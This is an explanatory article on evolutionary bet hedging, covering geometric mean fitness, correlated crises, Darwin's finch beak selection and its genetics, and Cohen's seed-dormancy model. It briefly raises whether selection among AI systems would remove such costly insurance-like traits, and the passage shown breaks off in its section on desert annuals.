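# Costly traits that pay only in rare crises, and whether selection among AI systems would remove them

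## How a trait can cost something every year and still win in the long run

Some inherited traits lower an organism's reproduction in most years but determine whether it survives a rare disaster. In certain desert plants, some seeds stay dormant even in a good spring, and in many bacterial colonies a few cells stop growing while their neighbours multiply. Both traits look wasteful in ordinary times, but after a drought or a dose of antibiotic, the descendants of organisms that have them may be the only ones left. Evolutionary biologists have worked out in some detail when natural selection keeps such traits and when it removes them. People have recently begun asking the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers also keep some candidate systems and drop others, often based on short tests in which nothing goes badly wrong.

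Offspring resemble their parents because they inherit their parents' genes. Organisms that share the relevant genes have the same *genotype*, or type, and a *lineage* is a group linked by descent that shares a type. The *fitness* of a type is the number of surviving offspring it leaves per generation. If one type leaves more than another, its share of the population grows. Natural selection is only this change in shares, and future conditions play no part in it. A *crisis* is a rare event that hits most of a population at once and kills a large share of it. An *insurance-like trait* lowers fitness in ordinary times and brings a large benefit in a crisis, regardless of what process maintains the trait.

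### Growth multiplies

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, starts with a simple example. One individual has two offspring, each of whom has two, which makes four grandchildren. Another has three offspring, each of whom has one, which makes three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one ends up larger because offspring numbers multiply across generations.

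The ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. It overstates growth over time. The right average for growth is the *geometric mean*, the constant factor that would produce the same total if it applied in every generation. It is the nth root of the product of the n values. For the second family, it is the square root of 3, about 1.73.

Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares a type whose fitness alternates between 2 and 3 with one whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, but after six generations the first has 216 descendants and the second has 64, and the gap widens quickly with time. Each total is the product of the fitnesses in every generation, so a single generation with no survivors reduces it to zero, however many good years come before or after.

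### A crisis one year in ten

Suppose two types of an annual organism live side by side, and crises come in one year out of ten on average. In good years, the hedged type produces a tenth fewer offspring than the unhedged type, and in return its numbers hold steady through a crisis.

| | Good year | Crisis year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged type | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
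| Hedged type | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.72 | 1.70 |

The arithmetic mean weights each kind of year by how often it occurs, giving 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81 for the unhedged type and 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.72 for the hedged type. The geometric mean uses the same weights as exponents, giving 2.0^0.9 × 0.1^0.1 ≈ 1.48 for the unhedged type and 1.8^0.9 × 1.0^0.1 ≈ 1.70 for the hedged type. The unhedged type therefore loses in the long run despite its higher arithmetic mean.

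Suppose the two types start a decade in equal numbers. After nine good years, each unhedged founder has 512 descendants and each hedged founder has about 198, so the unhedged type makes up 72% of the population and the hedge looks like a mistake. The crisis in the tenth year then cuts the 512 to 51 and leaves the 198 unchanged. After ten such decades, the hedged type would outnumber the unhedged type by more than 700,000 to one. No real population grows like this, but shortages of food or space that reduce both types by the same proportion don't change the ratio between them. The order of the years doesn't affect the final ratio either.

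The hedged type wins in the long run only if crises come often enough. In each good year the unhedged type gains on the hedged type by a factor of 2.0/1.8, or about 1.11, and in each crisis it falls behind by a factor of 10. It takes about 22 good years to make up for one crisis, so the unhedged type wins even in the long run if crises come less often than about once in 23 years. If crises come more often than two years in eleven, the hedged type has the higher arithmetic mean as well, and its success needs no special explanation. The interesting cases are between those two frequencies, where the hedged type wins in the long run despite its lower arithmetic mean.

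Textbooks often approximate the geometric mean as the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the mean, where the variance measures how far fitness swings around its average. This formula shows why steady fitness is an advantage. But as Frank notes, it works well only when the variance is small relative to the mean, and rare, deep crises break that condition. For the table above, it gives 1.72 for the unhedged type and 1.70 for the hedged one, which ranks them in the wrong order.

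Stearns points out that when bad years are far apart, risk-taking types can stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations. A small population may also die out before any long-run advantage appears. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026) simulated this situation in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*. Their organisms had a fast-growing form that died quickly in harsh periods and a slow-growing form that mostly survived them, and each parent passed on a probability of producing each form. Long-run growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were of the fast form, whereas the risk of extinction was lowest when almost none were. With mutation and room for only 100 individuals, the population evolved a mixture between these two. Larger populations evolved towards the mixture that maximised growth.

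A population goes extinct only if a harsh period lasts long enough to kill every member, and that takes longer in a larger population. The extinction rate therefore falls as the population grows, while the growth advantage of one mixture over another hardly changes. This result comes from a simulation, and the researchers name experiments on bacteria as the next step. If they are right, small populations should be more cautious than the geometric mean alone would predict.

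### Why the crisis must strike relatives together

The result so far depends on a bad year being bad for everyone. It reverses if misfortune strikes one individual in ten at random every year, instead of the whole population one year in ten. Each individual faces the same odds as before, but a large unhedged lineage now leaves very nearly 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81 offspring per head every year, while the hedged lineage leaves 1.72. The unhedged lineage keeps outgrowing the hedged one because only some of its members are unlucky in any given year.

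Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, use the proverb about eggs and baskets. Suppose a mother lays two eggs, and each nest has an even chance of flooding. If she puts both eggs in one nest, she ends with two young or none. If she uses two nests that flood independently, she has one chance in four of losing both, one in four of keeping both and an even chance of keeping one. The average is one survivor either way, but using two nests is less risky. In a large population, this lower risk gives two-nest mothers almost no advantage, because the lucky one-nest mothers make up for the unlucky ones within the same season. If building the second nest even slightly reduced the average number of surviving young, selection could remove the habit.

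John Gillespie showed in 1974 that when risks fall independently on individuals, the effective fitness of a type is its mean, minus its variance divided by the population size. Shpak's *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* restates the result. In a population of a thousand, only a thousandth of the variance is subtracted. A risky type with the higher mean therefore does better in a larger population, an effect the nest story leaves out.

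Frank describes both situations with a single quantity, the correlation in success between two randomly chosen members of the same type. If all members prosper or fail together, the correlation is 1 and the type's success varies as much as an individual's. If each member has its own luck, the correlation is close to zero and individual variance has almost no effect on the type. A hedge has to reduce the variance of the type as a whole, and little of that variance remains when members already meet different fates.

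Most real dangers fall somewhere in the middle, like a drought that spares a few valleys. Yasui (2022), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, varied the number of patches with independent conditions in a simulated population. With one or two patches, unhedged types often died out within ten generations. With three or more, extinctions stopped, and with five, hedging could spread only if it lowered mean fitness by 3% or less. The exact thresholds depend on the numbers Yasui chose, but a few independent patches were enough to remove most of the advantage of hedging.

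The outcome also depends on where competition takes place. Frank shows that if each patch limits its own numbers, a rare type has an advantage in every patch, and both types can persist indefinitely, whichever has the higher geometric mean. This is one reason Frank says the slogan that selection maximises geometric mean fitness "misleads as often as it helps". The slogan holds for a large, well-mixed population whose members share their good and bad years, as in the worked example.

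### Hedging, sensing and being sorted

In its strict sense, *bet hedging* is a strategy that lowers a single genotype's arithmetic mean fitness but raises its geometric mean fitness by making its fitness vary less between generations. It has two pure forms. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate both with a 1987 example from Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann, in which wet and dry years are equally common and no plant can tell in advance which is coming.

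| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed (44% dry form, 56% wet form) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist practises *conservative bet hedging*, in which every individual takes the same safe, middling form. It has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four and still replaces both specialists. An example would be a bird that lays somewhat fewer eggs each year than a good summer could support. The mixed genotype practises *diversified bet hedging*, in which one genotype produces several kinds of offspring so that some suit whatever conditions come. Many garden weeds do this when the seeds of one plant sprout in different years, a behaviour Dan Cohen modelled in 1966. Each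 plant of the mixed genotype takes as much risk as a specialist, but the plants do not all take the same risk, and in this example the mixed genotype does better than the generalist. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two forms as ends of a continuum, since a genotype can lower both the risk to each individual and the correlation between individuals.

*Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (Maloney, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves what share of a diversifying population should switch form in an extreme case where any mismatch with the environment is fatal. That share equals the probability that the environment switches, even if one environment is much richer than the other.

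*Plasticity* is the ability of one genotype to change its form or behaviour in response to a cue, as when human skin darkens in summer sun. When the cue is reliable, plasticity is usually better than hedging, because no individual has to carry the wrong form through a good year. It fails when a crisis comes without warning or the body responds too slowly. Unpredictable environments therefore favour hedging, though *Transgenerational Plasticity and Bet-Hedging* (2020) adds that natural conditions are rarely entirely predictable or entirely unpredictable.

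*Fluctuating selection*, by contrast, needs several genotypes. It favours different inherited variants at different times, so the population's make-up changes while each lineage stays the same. Some gene variants in fruit flies, for example, become more and less common with the seasons, although no individual fly hedges against the changing conditions. The weakness of this process is that adaptation lags behind those conditions. *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (2015) modelled inherited temperature preference and found that by the time a fly population had adapted to the cool spring, summer had arrived. A population whose preferences varied at random, without inheritance, grew faster.

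The last process can look just like diversified bet hedging, since in both a population contains several forms and a crisis spares some of them. Looking within a single genotype distinguishes the two. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* (2012) lists the use of genetically identical lines among the agreed criteria for demonstrating bet hedging. If the variety persists within such a line, one genotype is producing it. Otherwise, selection was acting on inherited differences, and a long enough period without a crisis could remove the variant that the next crisis requires.

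Caution alone doesn't prove hedging either. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes a small bird in winter that stores fat before nightfall. The fat makes it slower to escape a predator, but without it a cold night could be fatal. Because the bird faces this risk every night, the extra fat raises its *average* success. Haaland and colleagues call this insurance and reserve "bet hedging" for caution beyond the level that gives the highest average success. Both count as insurance-like traits in the broad sense.

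### A merchant's question and a disputed definition

The mathematics is older than evolutionary theory. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined Caius, a St Petersburg merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink, so the average loss is 500 rubles. Insurance costs 800, so on average the policy loses him money. Bernoulli compared the geometric means of Caius's possible fortunes with and without insurance and concluded, as Stearns recounts, that he should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and otherwise carry the risk himself. Bernoulli also advised diversifying by dividing goods exposed to danger into several portions.

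Biologists took a long time to reach the same idea. Cohen's 1966 paper on seeds noted the likeness to investment theory. The name "bet-hedging" came from Montgomery Slatkin's 1974 commentary on a model of Gillespie's, according to a 1989 review, *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*. That model concerned chance differences between individuals within a generation, a case where later work found little room for hedging. Slatkin compared only types with equal means and unequal variances. Seger and Brockmann's 1987 treatment made the sacrifice of average fitness part of the idea.

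Yasui wants to drop the requirement of a lower arithmetic mean and count as bet hedging any strategy that raises geometric mean fitness against unpredictable change. Yasui objects to the requirement partly because reviewers ask field biologists to show that a supposed hedger has the lower arithmetic mean, and the difference may not show over a few generations. In Yasui's simulations, each ten generations long, no setting produced the textbook pattern of a lower arithmetic mean and a higher geometric mean in more than half of the runs.

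In the worked example, the hedged type averages 1.64 offspring a year over a decade with two crises, and the unhedged type averages 1.62, so the cost built into the example does not show in that decade's record. About one decade in four has two or more crises.

That is a good argument for requiring less evidence from a ten-year field study, but a weaker one for changing the definition of bet hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko discuss frogs that spawned in several nests and had more offspring on average than frogs that did not. Such a habit would spread even if every year were alike, so calling it a hedge adds no explanation. It could still qualify under Yasui's definition. Yasui expects bet hedging to become "a universal law of biology", which suggests that the term would then exclude very little. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) criticizes both the orthodox definition and Yasui's, and proposes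 a richer classification of responses to unpredictable change. For sorting actual cases, the orthodox definition still seems more useful than Yasui's, because it separates traits that are beneficial on average from traits that survive only because growth is multiplicative.

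## Drought and beak size in Galápagos finches

Daphne Major is a dry island in the middle of the Galápagos, about a third of a square kilometre in size and 8 km from the nearest large islands. In 1973 the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues began to catch, measure and ring the finches there. The most common species was the medium ground finch (*Geospiza fortis*), a seed-eating bird of about 18 grams. An adult's beak no longer grows, so its size stays the same during a drought. The island is small enough for researchers to find nearly every nest and to notice when a ringed bird disappears, so when a drought came, they could compare the birds that died with those that survived.

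The Daphne measurements show that a large beak helped finches survive some droughts but not others. They provide less evidence than one might expect about its effect in wet years. The usual account is that a large beak is a burden in wet years and saves its owner in dry ones, which would make it a clear insurance-like trait.

### The drought of 1976–77

For *The classical case of character release* (1984), Boag and Grant counted the seeds of every plant species in 50 randomly placed one-square-metre plots on each visit. They also counted the finches and noted what ringed birds were eating, at least 100 observations at a time. They caught birds in fine nets, gave each one coloured rings and took several measurements, including beak depth, the height of the beak at the nostrils. They scored each kind of seed by multiplying its depth in millimetres by its hardness in kilograms of force and taking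 the square root. Seeds scoring below 1 counted as soft and those scoring 4 or more as hard.

Almost no rain fell between March 1976 and January 1978. The plants produced little new seed, and the small, soft seeds ran out first. The average score of the seeds in the squares rose from 1.03 in March 1976 to 6.53 in June 1977, while the total volume of seed fell by about three quarters. Most of the remaining hard food came from *Tribulus cistoides*, whose seeds sit inside a woody case. Hard seeds made up 6% of the finches' feeding in mid-1976 and 30% a year later.

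Only some finches could open the hard seeds. Birds that Boag and Grant saw eating only soft seeds had beaks averaging 9.28 mm deep, while birds they saw eating hard seeds averaged 9.95 mm. Grant (1992), in *Systematics and micro-evolution*, reports that 97 of the 640 ringed medium ground finches alive at the start of the drought (15%) survived to the end. The population's average beak depth rose from 9.42 to 9.96 mm because birds with small beaks died in greater numbers. One of them was female number 356, whose beak was 8.8 mm deep. She weighed 16 grams in 1975 and 11.7 grams when the researchers found her dying in May 1977. They estimated her chance of living through the drought at 6%, based on the survival of birds of her size.

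Some of the missing birds might have flown away instead of dying. Boag and Grant checked this by measuring 38 ringed adults they found dead. The dead birds were about the same size as the missing birds and significantly smaller than the survivors. None of the missing birds came back.

So far this is only a change in who was alive. For the population to evolve, the survivors also had to pass on their beaks. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences. One way to estimate it is to plot the size of grown offspring against the average size of their two parents and take the slope of the line. For beak depth on Daphne the slope was 0.79, from 39 pairs of parents and 82 offspring. The simplest prediction of evolutionary change is

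response in the next generation = heritability × change caused by selection.

Selection had raised average beak depth by about 5%, so the formula predicts a rise of about 0.79 × 5%, or 4%, in the next generation. Grant reports a rise of about 4%. For overall body size, the predicted change was 0.40 standard deviations and the observed change was 0.36. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely individuals are spread around their average.)

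Boag and Grant note that *Tribulus* comes from the Old World and has grown in the Galápagos for less than 300 years. A long history of droughts in which birds lived on this plant therefore cannot be what kept deep beaks in the population. This means a trait can determine which individuals survive a crisis even if it did not evolve for that crisis.

Price, Grant and Gibbs (1984), in *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, found that selection again favoured deep beaks and heavy bodies in the next dry periods, when many adults died in 1980 and 1982. This selection was much weaker than in 1976–77. By Grant's figures, 65% of the birds survived the dry spell of 1981–82, and selection on beak depth was a fifth as strong.

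### What a large beak costs in ordinary years

Three episodes in a row favoured large birds, yet the medium ground finches of Daphne are small for their species, so something must also have favoured small birds. Boag and Grant's explanation is that a large beak needs a large body to carry it, and a large body needs more food every day. They estimate that a 16-gram medium ground finch needs about 10 kilocalories a day, and that a 30-gram large ground finch, a related species, needs about 15.5. When small seeds are thinly scattered, a small bird can get enough food even if it spends most of its time searching, but a large bird cannot. Young finches feed only on soft food, so a large young bird needs the extra food before its large beak is of any use.

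This account of the cost is plausible, but there are fewer direct measurements. *Conflicting selection pressures and life history trade-offs* (Schluter, Price and Rowe, 1991) collects cases in which a trait helps at one stage of life and harms at another. Two of the cases concern body size in Darwin's finches. Large size helped adults survive, but it made young birds less likely to survive and early breeding less likely.

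Beak size and body size are strongly correlated in these finches, so a disadvantage of one will usually show up as a disadvantage of the other, but neither result isolates the effect of the beak. Other evidence suggests that the advantages and disadvantages of size roughly cancel. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002), Grant and Grant cite earlier work in which size and shape had little influence on lifetime fitness, measured as the number of offspring that survived to breed. The hedged type in the earlier worked example lost exactly a tenth of its offspring in every good year, but nobody has a comparable figure for a large beak on Daphne. The safest reading is that large size is a disadvantage at some stages of life, and that the total disadvantage over a lifetime is small, variable or hard to detect.

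### Droughts that favoured small beaks

At the end of 1982 an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought heavy rain. *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches* (Gibbs and Grant, 1987) reports 1,359 mm, ten times the previous wet-season maximum. The total weight of seed on the island grew about tenfold, and the share made up of small seeds rose from 20% to more than 80%. Some finches bred as many as eight times.

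From mid-1984 to the end of 1985 the island was dry again, as it had been in 1977. The finches did not breed, and 64% of the medium ground finches died. But this time the seeds on the ground were mostly small, and small birds survived better than large ones. Average beak size fell by 2–3%, and the next generation was smaller too.

In Grant and Grant's thirty-year record (1972 to 2001), selection acted on body size about once every three years. In the medium ground finch it favoured large and small birds equally often. Most episodes were weak, but selection during the 1977 drought was far stronger than usual. The researchers could predict the response from one generation to the next fairly well by multiplying heritability by selection. They could not predict change over decades, because the direction of selection depended on rain and seeds that nobody could forecast. They add that if they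 had stopped after ten years, they would have seen only one lasting difference from the starting point, in the beak size of the medium ground finch, and would have drawn different conclusions.

The most striking reversal came later, after large ground finches (*Geospiza magnirostris*) settled on Daphne. Two females and three males had settled there and bred in late 1982. Birds of this species weigh about 30 grams and can extract *Tribulus* seeds roughly three times as fast as the medium ground finches that are able to do so. For twenty years there were too few of them to have much effect, but by 2003 there were about 350.

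*Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) describes a later drought, in which 16 mm of rain fell in 2003 and 25 mm in 2004, compared with 24 mm in the drought of 1977. Neither the large nor the medium ground finch bred. At the start of 2004 there were about 150 large ground finches and 235 medium ones, and together they stripped the island of *Tribulus* seeds. In the 1970s, a large ground finch opened between 9 and 22 of the woody cases that hold these seeds in a few minutes of observation. In 2004 the researchers watched at least 90 birds for the same length of time, and none got seeds from more than two cases. Every dead finch they examined had an empty stomach.

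Medium ground finches with large beaks needed more food than those with small beaks, and a stronger competitor had now taken the hard seeds that large-beaked birds had lived on in 1977. The smallest birds could probably survive on tiny seeds that weren't worth the other birds' effort to collect, although the Grants have no feeding observations to confirm this. The medium ground finch population fell to 83 birds, and the survivors had markedly smaller beaks. The next generation's beaks were smaller by 0.70 standard deviations, the largest evolutionary change in 33 years of study.

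The table compares the episodes. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the survivors' average beak depth and that of the whole population before selection.

| Period | Food supply | Share surviving | Favoured | Change in beak depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | Small seeds gone, hard seeds left | 15% | Large | +0.60 |
| 1981–82 | Dry, food shortage less severe | 65% | Large | +0.12 |
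| 1984–85 | Dry, mostly small seeds left | 36% | Small | −0.18 |
| 2004–05 | Hard seeds eaten by a competitor | About 35% | Small | −0.94 (males), −0.91 (females) |

The evidence that the large ground finch caused the last reversal is good but not conclusive. The droughts of 1977 and 2004 are two events on one island, and nobody could rerun either without the competitor. The Grants say that proof would take replicated experiments. But rainfall was nearly the same in both droughts, the island had the same plants, and the Grants had direct evidence that the competitor ate the food in question. The competitor also suffered as a result, and by 2005 only 13 large ground finches remained on the island, despite having the best beak for hard seeds.

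The hedged type in the worked example always did well in a crisis because the example contained only one kind of crisis. Rainfall on Daphne was much the same in 1977 and 2004, but opposite traits survived, so knowing that droughts recur was not enough to predict which beak would be useful in them. A lineage that had become uniformly large-beaked after 1977 would have been poorly insured against the next two severe dry periods.

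### The genes behind the beak

In 2016 Lamichhaney and colleagues traced part of the change in 2004–05 to a single stretch of DNA, in a paper reproduced with notes in Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*. They compared the genomes of small, medium and large species and found a region that differed consistently with size. Its four genes include *HMGA2*, which also affects height in humans. The region has two main versions, L, which is common in large birds, and S, which is common in small ones. Each finch inherits one copy from each parent, so it can be LL, LS or SS. Among 133 medium ground finches, these combinations accounted for 27% of the variation in beak size, and LS birds had beaks of intermediate size.

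The team then tested 71 birds from the drought of 2004–05, 37 that survived and 34 that died. The S version made up 61% of the copies among survivors and 37% among the dead. From this they calculated a *selection coefficient*, the proportion by which a type's fitness falls short of the best type's, of 0.59 against LL birds. LL birds therefore had about 41% of the fitness of SS birds during the drought, a very large disadvantage for differences at one place in the genome. With only 71 birds, the estimated coefficient is uncertain by about 0.15 either way.

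In the same data, S made up about half of all copies before the drought, counting survivors and dead together, and 61% among the survivors. Roughly two in five of the survivors' copies were therefore still the large version, even after the strongest selection the Grants had recorded. Some of these copies survived in birds with one copy of each version, and some in LL birds whose beaks were small for other genetic or environmental reasons.

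Enbody, Sendell-Price and colleagues extended this to 3,955 finches from Daphne in *Community-wide genome sequencing reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution* (2023). They found six places in the genome that together explain 45% of the variation in the medium ground finch's beak size. The most important is the region around *HMGA2*, which they describe as a *supergene*, a set of neighbouring genes that birds inherit as a block. Human height, by contrast, depends on a great many variants with tiny effects. When a few variants have large effects, selection can change a population's beaks quickly, provided those variants are already present.

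*A supergene and genomic mosaicism are associated with phenotypic evolution in Galápagos tree finches* (Sebastianelli Arbelaez, Enbody and colleagues, October 2026) dates the split between the large and small versions to between 900,000 and 1.1 million years ago, early in the history of Darwin's finches. Both versions still occur in the medium ground finch and in the medium tree finch, a more distant relative. But a species can lose one of them. Every small tree finch in the study had two copies of the small version.

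A tree finch on the western islands of Isabela and Fernandina shows how a population can acquire the missing version. It has a medium-sized beak, and biologists classify it as a large tree finch. Most of its genome closely resembles that of the small tree finch, but all the sampled birds carry the large version of the supergene. Sebastianelli Arbelaez and colleagues think that repeated interbreeding with small tree finches replaced most of the genome of a larger-beaked population, while selection kept the large version in place. The two forms now live on the same islands with different beaks, and the supergene is the main genetic difference between them outside the sex chromosomes.

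### Why the large beak is not a hedge

The finches are a case of fluctuating selection, and Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, calls them the best-known natural example with a known cause. An LL finch tends to have a large beak in every year, and so do its LL offspring, so its line does well in a drought like that of 1977 and badly in one like that of 2004. This differs from bet hedging, in which a single genotype gives up some average fitness for steadier fitness.

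One might object that two LS parents are practising diversified bet hedging. Of every four chicks they produce, on average one is LL, two are LS and one is SS, so some of the brood might survive either kind of drought.

The finch population does resemble a hedging genotype, but its mixture of beak sizes depends on both versions of the supergene being present. If a drought left only SS birds, their descendants would all be SS unless immigration, interbreeding or a very unlikely series of mutations brought back the large version. A hedging genotype, by contrast, can produce its several forms again from a few identical survivors. Some finch genotypes may still produce a wider spread of beak sizes than others and benefit from it across droughts. To show that, researchers would have to find inherited differences in the spread itself, not just in beak size.

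The finches on Daphne retain *standing genetic variation*, the inherited differences already present in a population before conditions change. A population that contains both large and small beaks can respond to either kind of drought within a generation, without waiting for a new mutation. This helps the population survive but does little for most of its members. In 1977, 85% of the ringed birds died, but because of this variation the other 15% included enough large-beaked birds for the population to recover.

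Bell argues that frequent reversals in selection slow the loss of variation, because a variant that declines in one episode gains in another before it disappears. In most of the long-running studies Bell compiled, on animals from snails to water fleas, selection varied so much relative to its average that it must often have changed direction, though Bell acknowledges that chance errors in small samples exaggerate these swings. A long enough run of droughts of one kind could still eliminate the variant needed in the next kind, since selection does not preserve variants for future use. This did not happen in 1977, when Boag and Grant found that the average beak size of medium ground finches shifted but the spread of sizes did not change significantly.

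Interbreeding between species adds to the reserve of genetic variation. Small ground finches (*Geospiza fuliginosa*) regularly fly to Daphne from the larger island of Santa Cruz, and a few mate with medium ground finches. Boag and Grant estimated that mixed pairs made up 1% to 3.5% of the medium ground finch's breeding pairs in 1976 and 1978. In their simple simulation, interbreeding brought beak depth back down to its pre-drought level in three generations when 10% of pairs were mixed, and in about 40 generations when 1% were. At the observed rates, interbreeding was too slow to undo the effect of a drought by itself, but it kept supplying variants associated with small beaks. All 14 small ground finches that Lamichhaney and colleagues tested had only the S version, which suggests that past interbreeding helped the medium ground finch respond in 2004–05. Uppsala University's *Genome study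 reveals 30 years of Darwin's finch evolution* likewise attributes the medium ground finch's shrinking beak to both drought and genes from the small ground finch.

Part of the reserve therefore lies outside the population that uses it. By 1978, all but one of the 33 small ground finches ringed on Daphne since 1975 had disappeared, so the island could not have stored their genes in a resident population. Santa Cruz could, because it is larger and has humid highlands where birds can find food when the lowlands are dry. Medium ground finches also differ between islands. *The terroir of the finch* (2022) reports an average beak depth of 8.7 mm on Daphne and about 11.3 mm at two sites on Santa Cruz, where the birds also vary more. These differences would help the Daphne population only if birds from elsewhere moved there and bred, which Grant and Grant found medium ground finches very rarely did.

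Interbreeding can greatly increase variation in beak shape. Between 1973 and 2001, the variance of beak shape among common cactus finches on Daphne more than doubled. When Grant and Grant removed known hybrids and their immediate descendants from the data, the increase almost vanished.

Crises seem to push the traits of Caribbean anole lizards in a more consistent direction than those of the finches. For *Hurricane-induced selection on the morphology of an island lizard* (2018), Colin Donihue and colleagues measured lizards on two small islands in the Turks and Caicos shortly before Hurricane Irma in 2017 and returned after Irma and Hurricane Maria. On average, the lizards they found on the second visit had larger toe pads, longer front legs and shorter upper hind legs. When the researchers turned a leaf blower on lizards clinging to a perch, the wind caught the hind legs first, which may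 explain why long ones were a handicap. Unlike the Grants, who followed ringed birds, they compared samples taken from the population before and after the storms.

In a second paper, *Hurricane effects on Neotropical lizards span geographic and phylogenetic scales* (2020), Donihue and colleagues reported that the larger toe pads persisted into the next generation. They also compared 12 island populations of a related species and found larger toe pads where more hurricanes had struck in the previous 70 years. Strong wind tests a lizard's grip in much the same way each time, so repeated storms can leave a lasting difference between populations. Droughts on Daphne have favored different beaks at different times, because the best beak depends on what food remains.

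## Seeds that wait in the ground, and crops bred not to wait

A desert annual sprouts, flowers, sets seed and dies within one season. If the rain stops soon after it sprouts, the plant usually dies before setting seed. In many of these species, some seeds stay dormant even after a good soaking and survive in the soil until a later year. Biologists call this store of living seeds the *seed bank*. A single plant can produce both seeds that sprout the next season and seeds that wait, so seed dormancy is a much better candidate for diversified bet hedging than the finches' beak size. Biologists can also predict exactly how many seeds should wait, and they have tested this prediction in several species with mixed results.

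### The best fraction to sprout

*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds either sprout, with a yield that depends on the year, or stay dormant in the soil. In the simplest version, each year is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and seeds cannot detect in advance which kind is coming. A fraction G of the seeds sprouts every year. A seed that sprouts in a good year yields Y new seeds, and one that sprouts in a bad year yields none. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s, whether the year is good or bad.

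Rees (1994) describes the two extremes. A genotype whose seeds all sprout at the first chance has the highest arithmetic mean fitness, but disappears in the first year reproduction fails. A genotype whose seeds never sprout also disappears, because its seeds gradually die in the soil. The best fraction of seeds to sprout lies between these extremes.

For each seed in the soil at the start of a year, the genotype has GY + (1 − G)s seeds after a good year and (1 − G)s after a bad one. Its long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of the two, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs:

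W = [GY + (1 − G)s]^p × [(1 − G)s]^(1 − p).

W is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm is easier to work with:

ln W = p ln[s + G(Y − s)] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − G)s].

A small increase in G raises the first term, because more seeds sprout in good years, and lowers the second, because fewer seeds survive bad ones. At the best fraction the two effects cancel:

p(Y − s)/[s + G(Y − s)] = (1 − p)/(1 − G).

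Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain G gives

G* = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

The formula applies when pY is greater than s, meaning that a sprouting seed leaves more seeds, on average, than a dormant one. If p = 0.8, Y = 10 and s = 0.5, then G* = (8 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5), or about 0.79, so the best genotype holds back roughly a fifth of its seeds every year. The table compares this genotype with other strategies under the same conditions.

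| Fraction sprouting | Seeds after a good year | Seeds after a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 5.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 2.86 |
| 0.79 | 8.00 | 0.11 | 6.42 | 3.36 |
| 0.95 | 9.53 | 0.03 | 7.63 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 8.00 | 0 |

The best strategy has an arithmetic mean about a fifth below the highest possible. The table also shows that the exact fraction of seeds held back matters less than one might expect. A genotype that holds back only 5% of its seeds grows about as fast in the long run as one that holds back half, and both do fairly well, but a genotype that holds back none dies out.

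When Y is large, the best fraction is almost exactly p. With Y = 100 in the example, it is 0.799. With Y this large, dormant seeds add almost nothing to the total in a good year, so a good year multiplies the genotype by about GY and a bad year by (1 − G)s. Taking logarithms separates Y and s into terms that don't depend on G, leaving p ln G + (1 − p) ln(1 − G), which is largest when G equals p. A richer good year raises the growth of every genotype by the same factor, so it gives no reason to hold back fewer seeds. Maloney and colleagues proved the same rule for populations in which any mismatch with the environment is fatal.

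The result depends heavily on bad years being close to total failures. In Cohen's model, if a sprouting seed leaves b seeds in a bad year instead of none, some dormancy is worthwhile only when s × [p/Y + (1 − p)/b] is greater than 1. In the example, this requires b to be below about 0.1. A plant that left even one seed for every five seedlings in bad years would do best with no dormancy. Testing the model in the field therefore requires good records of the worst years, when there are the fewest plants to count.

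### Desert annuals in Arizona and California

Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, tested the prediction within one species, *Plantago insularis*, a common winter annual of the Sonoran and Mojave Deserts. They chose 12 sites whose average winter rainfall ranged from 53 to 171 mm and used weather records covering 23 to 120 winters per site. They counted a winter as wet enough for sprouting if at least one month had more than 17 mm of rain, and such a winter as good for growth if the next two months had more than 24 and 30 mm, respectively.

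In real deserts, some winters are too dry for any seed to sprout. Cohen's simple model leaves these winters out, so Clauss and Venable added them as a third kind of year. The formula for the best fraction stayed the same, except that p became the share of good winters among those with enough rain for seeds to sprout. That share ranged from 11% at Sentinel to 78% at Florence, both in Arizona. For four of the populations, they then counted the seedlings and the seeds left in the soil in each of four winters.

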